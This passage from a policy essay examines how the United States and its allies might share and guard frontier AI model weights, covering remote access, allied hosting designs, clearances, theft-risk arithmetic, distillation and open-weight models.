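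A common security standard might therefore help most if governments agreed on it before a crisis, so that an emergency order could exempt approved recipients from the start. But it would not address every American concern, because even an approved recipient could use a model's hacking abilities against American interests or find flaws in American systems before their owners had fixed them.

Allies have mainly objected to the lack of warning and of published criteria. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A customer with employees in Canada went to court and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Britain was more restrained in public. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic.

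Woodward and Rogoyski compare allied access to frontier models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterward kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. On this view, even a rarely used power to cut off allies gives them a reason to spend heavily on alternatives. The comparison has limits, because a navigation system can serve for decades, while a national AI model would need constant and increasingly expensive replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of states could keep up.

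### Using a model and holding its weights

The 2026 disputes were about using models that stayed on the developers' computers, not moving weights abroad. Because these two kinds of access create different risks, the disputes are only indirect evidence of how the United States would respond to an ally that asked to host a model.

| Access | What the ally receives | What it must protect | How the developer can end it |
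|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote use | Answers with normal safeguards | Login keys and its own questions | Close the account |
| Vetted remote use | Answers with fewer safeguards | Login keys and sensitive results, such as unknown software flaws | Remove the ally from the partner list |
| Testing before release | Answers from an unreleased model | Test results and ways around the safeguards | Withhold the next model |
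| Hosted weights | A copy in the ally's data center | The weights, their keys and everything above | Stop releasing keys, if the developer controls them |

Someone with a stolen login can query a model but not copy its weights, as with the contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April. A standard for protecting weights would therefore be mostly irrelevant to a British tester who works over a secure connection, but it would matter a great deal if the tester wanted the model hosted in a government building in London.

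American law has also treated remote access and the transfer of weights differently. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The June letter instead treated access to a model as a controlled "release". Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had it. If a court agreed that the bureau lacked this power, the government would lose its main tool for cutting off foreign users. Its power to stop a company from sending weights abroad would be less affected, because that involves an actual transfer.

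Hosting a model can give an ally more lasting access if the ally controls the keys. Suppose Britain had been running Fable 5 in a government data center on June 12. Under the protected-hardware arrangement described earlier, Anthropic could have complied with the order by letting the machine's permission expire. If Britain had held the keys, the model could have kept running that evening, but Britain would have had to choose between switching it off and defying its closest ally, because the order also covered transfers within a foreign country.

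An American official deciding whether to let Britain host a model would therefore have to consider two risks. A thief might copy the weights, though a common security level could make this less likely. The British government might also keep using the model after the United States had asked it to stop, which better security would not prevent.

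## Designs for a common allied weight-security standard

Once an ally holds a copy of a model's weights, the developer, its government and the host government all have an interest in how the ally guards them, so they need to agree in advance on who makes each decision. The table compares four ways to assign these decisions. Only remote access is in use today, so the entries for the other three are illustrative.

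| Decision | Common minimum, national inspection | Mutual recognition | Joint accreditor | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the model's level | Producing country, from a list all five governments have agreed | Producing country, under its own rules | Joint board | Producing country or developer |
| Who inspects the site | Host country, using common tests | Host country, using its own tests | Team from several countries | Producing country |
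| Who accepts the risk | Host official for the site; developer and its government for the copy | Host official, whose approval the others accept | Joint board | Developer and its government |
| How breaches are reported | Site tells the developer and host authority, which tells the other four governments | Host authority tells the governments that recognize its approval | Site tells the board directly | Developer reports stolen weights; ally reports stolen logins |
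| Who can suspend access | Host, developer or producing country | Host; producing country can also stop recognizing the approval | Board, and probably the producing country | Developer or producing country |

The common minimum depends on the agreed list, which might require SL4 for a model able to help design new biological weapons. The governments would negotiate the list before they had to decide about any particular model, as the UKUSA boards did with their joint lists. National inspection makes the design easier to accept because it keeps foreign officials out of the host's secure buildings. However, a Canadian and an Australian inspector may apply the same test with different rigor, and the developer would see only the result.

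Mutual recognition would spare the governments from repeating each other's inspections, but it may require more trust than they have. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept only fairly simple product evaluations from one another, and evaluating whether a site can keep out a foreign intelligence service is much more complex.

A joint accreditation board would produce more consistent results and need only one team of specialists, who are scarce. It could also give developers a seat, which the existing panels for shared military networks do not. But the host country would have to admit foreign inspectors to a building that may contain its own secrets, and the United States would probably not let the board overrule it on an American model.

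Joint inspection has a limited precedent. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The companies gave the British testers details of those safeguards and tools that are not public. The tests concerned misuse of the models rather than theft of the weights, but they show that American developers will sometimes let a foreign government examine sensitive internal work.

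Remote access creates no extra copy, so the ally doesn't need a site built to protect weights, though it may still need common rules for its testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A black-box tester sees only the model's answers, a white-box tester can examine its internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between. White-box access can come close to holding the weights, so it needs much stricter protection. The main drawback of remote access for an ally is that someone else can switch it off, as the order of June 2026 showed.

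### A second site near Ottawa

Suppose an American developer has trained a new model, and Canada wants a copy in a government data center near Ottawa. Under a common minimum with national inspection, the process might run as follows:

1. CAISI and the British institute test the model before release. They find that it can break into well-defended networks and help experts design new biological weapons.
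2. The US government finds these abilities on the joint list and assigns the model SL4. The other governments have two weeks to object.
3. American inspectors check that the developer's own site meets SL4.
4. Canada explains why it needs a copy. Its analysts want to use the model on SECRET material, on a network with no outside connection, so remote access would not work.
5. The Canadian authorities clear the people who will run the site and inspect the building, machines and procedures. A test team tries to steal a file of dummy weights.
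6. A senior Canadian official accepts the remaining risk for one copy, on named machines, for 12 months. The developer signs a hosting contract, and the US government authorizes the export.
7. Two people take the encrypted weights to Ottawa on disks, and the key travels separately. Staff at the site compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer recorded.
8. The site reports any suspected compromise to the developer and the Canadian authorities within 24 hours, and Canada informs the other governments. The approval lapses after 12 months unless Canada renews it.

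The governments already have some practice at the first step. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain also planned to publish best practice on model evaluation in the same month. This could help other countries run comparable tests.

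Today the process would probably stop at the third step, because no major developer commits to SL4 in its published policies. Canada could build an SL4 site and still hold weights that are easier to steal from the developer's own site in California. The governments could let both sites operate at a lower level temporarily, but they would be accepting a risk that, under their own list, they should avoid.

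The inspection in step 5 would be difficult too, because some of the necessary tests do not exist. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared the 126 safeguards in RAND's SL2 through SL4 with five existing standards. They found no detailed standard for several safeguards, including output limits, attempts by a test team to steal weights, and the four independent layers of defense at SL4. Inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a site has three layers or four. Canada would at least benefit from using nearly the same catalogue of controls as the United States.

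A matching fingerprint in step 7 shows that nobody altered the file on the way. *AI Integrity* recommends that a standard include this kind of check, along with proof of which instructions a running model has received. A matching fingerprint cannot show that the original had no backdoor, so Canada would still depend on the developer's security during training.

The developer could partly get around RAND's SL4 rule against third-party access by having its own cleared staff run the machines in Ottawa. Canada would then have the copy on its territory but would need a foreign company's employees to keep it running.

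### Clearing a private developer

Anthropic and OpenAI employ many people who have never held a security clearance, and some who are not American. To take part in the Ottawa arrangement, a developer would probably need:

- a government sponsor with an established need for the work
- cleared staff at both sites, including enough people to apply the two-person rule during holidays and illness
- a cleared site, with a room where staff can read classified warnings about threats
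- a check on whether foreign investors could influence the company
- contracts that allow government inspectors into the site, including any part that a cloud company owns

Only about 270 people, plus the host's staff, may need clearances. RAND's SL3 limits on access to the weights add up to at most 170 people, and the SL4 security team would add about 100. The developer would not have to clear every researcher and salesperson.

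The grounds on which a government would clear a developer's employees are less obvious. Clearances exist for classified material, and a company's weights are not normally classified. A government could classify some weights, which would bring in cleared sites and need-to-know rules, or it could hire the company for classified work. Mitch and colleagues suggest a lighter alternative, in which the government helps developers vet employees through existing screening programs like the one for transportation workers. This check would be easier to extend to the whole industry, but an ally that requires a Security Check or its equivalent might not accept it.

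Clearances would also let the government warn developers about spies. Mitch and colleagues point out that cleared employees could not share the details with most of their coworkers and would need access to a secure room. Google already handles classified data, but newer developers may lack the facilities. The government could instead remove the sensitive sources from a warning and send the rest to people without clearances.

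Nationality causes a separate problem. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American companies may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it, so a developer that decided by itself to keep foreigners away from its weights could break the law. The paper concludes that companies are unlikely to move to SL4 or SL5 unless the government requires and helps all of them to do so. A rule written by one government might still exclude the citizens of its allies. A common standard could let an Australian engineer with an Australian clearance work on the weights in California, which would benefit both the developer and Australia.

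### What others have proposed

Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and published in 2025, has the most detailed plan for allied sharing. The United States and its allies would jointly pay for the computers that train frontier models. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Members could use the finished model remotely, or, if security was good enough, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. The license holder would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that license holders did not copy the weights or train the model to do dangerous things.

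Under the plan, the US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. It would also have the best access, as it does in the F-35 fighter program, where a partner's tier depends partly on how much it pays. Allies could complain or leave, and Belfield thinks they have some leverage because the project needs Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy. Most of that leverage lies outside the Five Eyes, and Australia and New Zealand would have less to bargain with.

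Belfield ranks an allied project above a purely private or national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgment, but the security ranking fits the argument that every additional participant gives spies another way in. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project. Belfield also notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to that project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Given that precedent, allies that help pay for an AI project would be wise to get a written agreement guaranteeing their access.

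Woodward and Rogoyski take the ally's perspective, and their plan doesn't depend on a common security level. They want allied governments to negotiate assurances like those countries already seek for energy and defense supplies. The producing country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off. It would also keep access open for allied cyber defense agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders when it restricted everyone else.

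These promises would be much quicker to write than a technical standard, but also easier to break. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that such assurances are never fully credible, so they recommend storing weights domestically as a fallback, mainly those of open-weight or licensed models, with enough computers to run them. They estimate that suitable national infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. That would probably not cover SL4 protection. Independent testing, including staff, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

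Woodward and Rogoyski also expect producing countries to ask for something in return, which could include security commitments. In their example, however, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Even if an ally meets a high security standard, the United States may care more about its trade policy.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a first step that the United States would take alone. The Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centers would agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The trial would produce the evidence that every design in the table lacks, because nobody has yet published results from a working site of this kind. If Washington invited British or Canadian inspectors, it could also see whether they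 reached the same conclusions as American inspectors.

The newest international plan is much broader. In November 2026 the United States and a group of partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports nine governments in all, while Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports ten. Radar Digital describes a declaration under the Pax Silica initiative, with five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. The reported focus is on supply chains, though one of the groups could conceivably take up weight security.

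The Hoover Institution has suggested overlapping circles of allied cooperation, so that the closest partners could go further than the rest. A weight-security standard could grow this way, perhaps starting with two countries. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* calls for Britain and Canada to form a partnership on using AI and admit others later. Those two could agree on security levels without the United States, but they would have few frontier weights of their own to protect.

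### More copies, more exposure

Each new site gives thieves another target. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every site has a 3% chance of losing the weights in a given year and that the risks are independent. With one site in each of the five countries, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵ = 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.141, or about 14%

Over three years, the chance would be about 37%, compared with 9% for a single site. Each site would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.6% to bring the total for five sites back down to 3% a year. A standard that only made allied sites as safe as the developer's would therefore leave the weights much less safe than before.

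The usual comparison of one site with five may be unfair, however, because a model in public service already runs in several data centers. If a developer has five sites with the same 3% risk, adding a sixth in an allied country raises the total yearly risk from 14% to about 17%. The comparison is fairer for a model that the developer keeps in a single isolated facility, and an ally should expect a much harder negotiation over it.

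Real risks are also not independent. If all the sites use the same flawed encryption device, an attacker who discovers the flaw could get into all of them. But thieves gain little from stealing the same weights twice, so what matters is whether any site fails. A capable attacker will look for the weakest one. If four sites each have a 3% risk and the fifth has 10%, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 20%, even before the attacker concentrates on the fifth.

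The best argument for remote access is that it avoids this calculation. A government should have to show why it needs a copy of the weights, as in step 4 of the example. Working on an isolated network and keeping essential services running if the cables to America fail are good reasons, but lower cost or slightly faster answers probably are not.

### The slowest office and the weakest member

The Australian Department of Defence took an average of 285 days to process an authorization in 2020–21. If an allied agency had begun a process of that length for Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, it would have finished on March 24, 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months into that period. An ally that approved each model separately could spend most of its time approving models that already had newer versions.

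The best reply is to approve sites rather than models. Once the Ottawa site has SL4 approval, a new SL4 model would need a capability test, export permission and a fingerprint check, but not another site inspection. This works as long as new models stay at the same level and run on the same machines. If the next model needs SL5, Canada might need a new building. It therefore makes sense for a government to build for the level it expects to need in a few years, though this costs more at the start.

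Writing the standard could take longer than applying it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on releasing open-weight models safely, calls formal routes such as ISO certification "sluggish" compared with AI advances, and recommends intermediate steps in the meantime. NIST has a pilot project to publish early drafts of AI standards faster. Mitch and colleagues warn that moving too fast can lock in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one. No public source appears to give the cost or approval time of an actual SL4 site, so any timetable for one is largely guesswork.

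A common standard may also be limited to what its least capable member can meet. The government with the smallest budget has a reason to ask for easier requirements, and the other four may agree so that it stays in. Mitch and colleagues expect something similar in voluntary schemes for companies, where strict rules discourage them from joining.

The governments can avoid much of this problem by not making the standard a test of membership. New Zealand could help write the SL4 requirements without having an SL4 site, and use remote access until it needed one. Each building would be approved separately, so a weak site could not receive a copy of the weights just because its government was a member. Members would have to be willing to refuse each other, which is harder diplomatically than technically. A few surprise inspections by another member would help, as would published rules for suspension,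 like the corrective plans and graduated penalties that Mitch and colleagues describe for an American regulator.

Someone would also have to oversee the inspectors. In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, audit methods for AI companies ranked seventh in importance and incident sharing ranked second. Incident sharing matters to every design that keeps one country's weights in another country's building.

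### Capabilities that spread without theft

Even perfect weight security would not keep a capability secret forever, because a developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, requires no access to the stronger model's weights and may need only ordinary accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

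The output limits that protect weights do little against distillation. The 100 gigabytes a year in RAND's SL4 example would hold about 33 million one-page answers, each usable as a training example. Developers need other defenses, such as monitoring for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions. IFP wants several US government bodies and Congress to help developers with this. An ally hosting a copy would have to monitor its own users in the same way, because the developer might not be able to see their questions.

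Open-weight models weaken the case for secrecy more directly, because anyone can download them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), cheaper Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American ones in hacking ability, and sooner, than intelligence agencies expected. The British-American tests of Kimi K3, as Woodward and Rogoyski summarize them, give a more exact picture:

| Test | Kimi K3 (open weights) | Leading closed models |
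|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's own code, out of 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same results. Someone who stole the weights might have, because they could remove the safeguards. The gap in the table is therefore a reasonable rough measure of what an attacker would have gained by stealing weights in July 2026. The gap was large for the hardest tasks, but an open model had already completed the whole attack once.

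Weight security mainly gains time, which can be very valuable because a few months may be enough for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model can find. A sensible standard would also lower a model's security level as open models catch up, much as the EU code of practice stops requiring protection for models less capable than a downloadable one. Allies could then move their protection to the next model instead of paying for guards and shielded rooms long after open models had matched the old one.

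Open weights also give allies an alternative to hosting an American frontier model. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 AI processors, which all five governments could obtain. A government that can run such a model at home could still use it if Washington cut off access to American models, though it would have to trust a Chinese developer's training or check the model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models in July. They advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights rather than rely on downloading them later.
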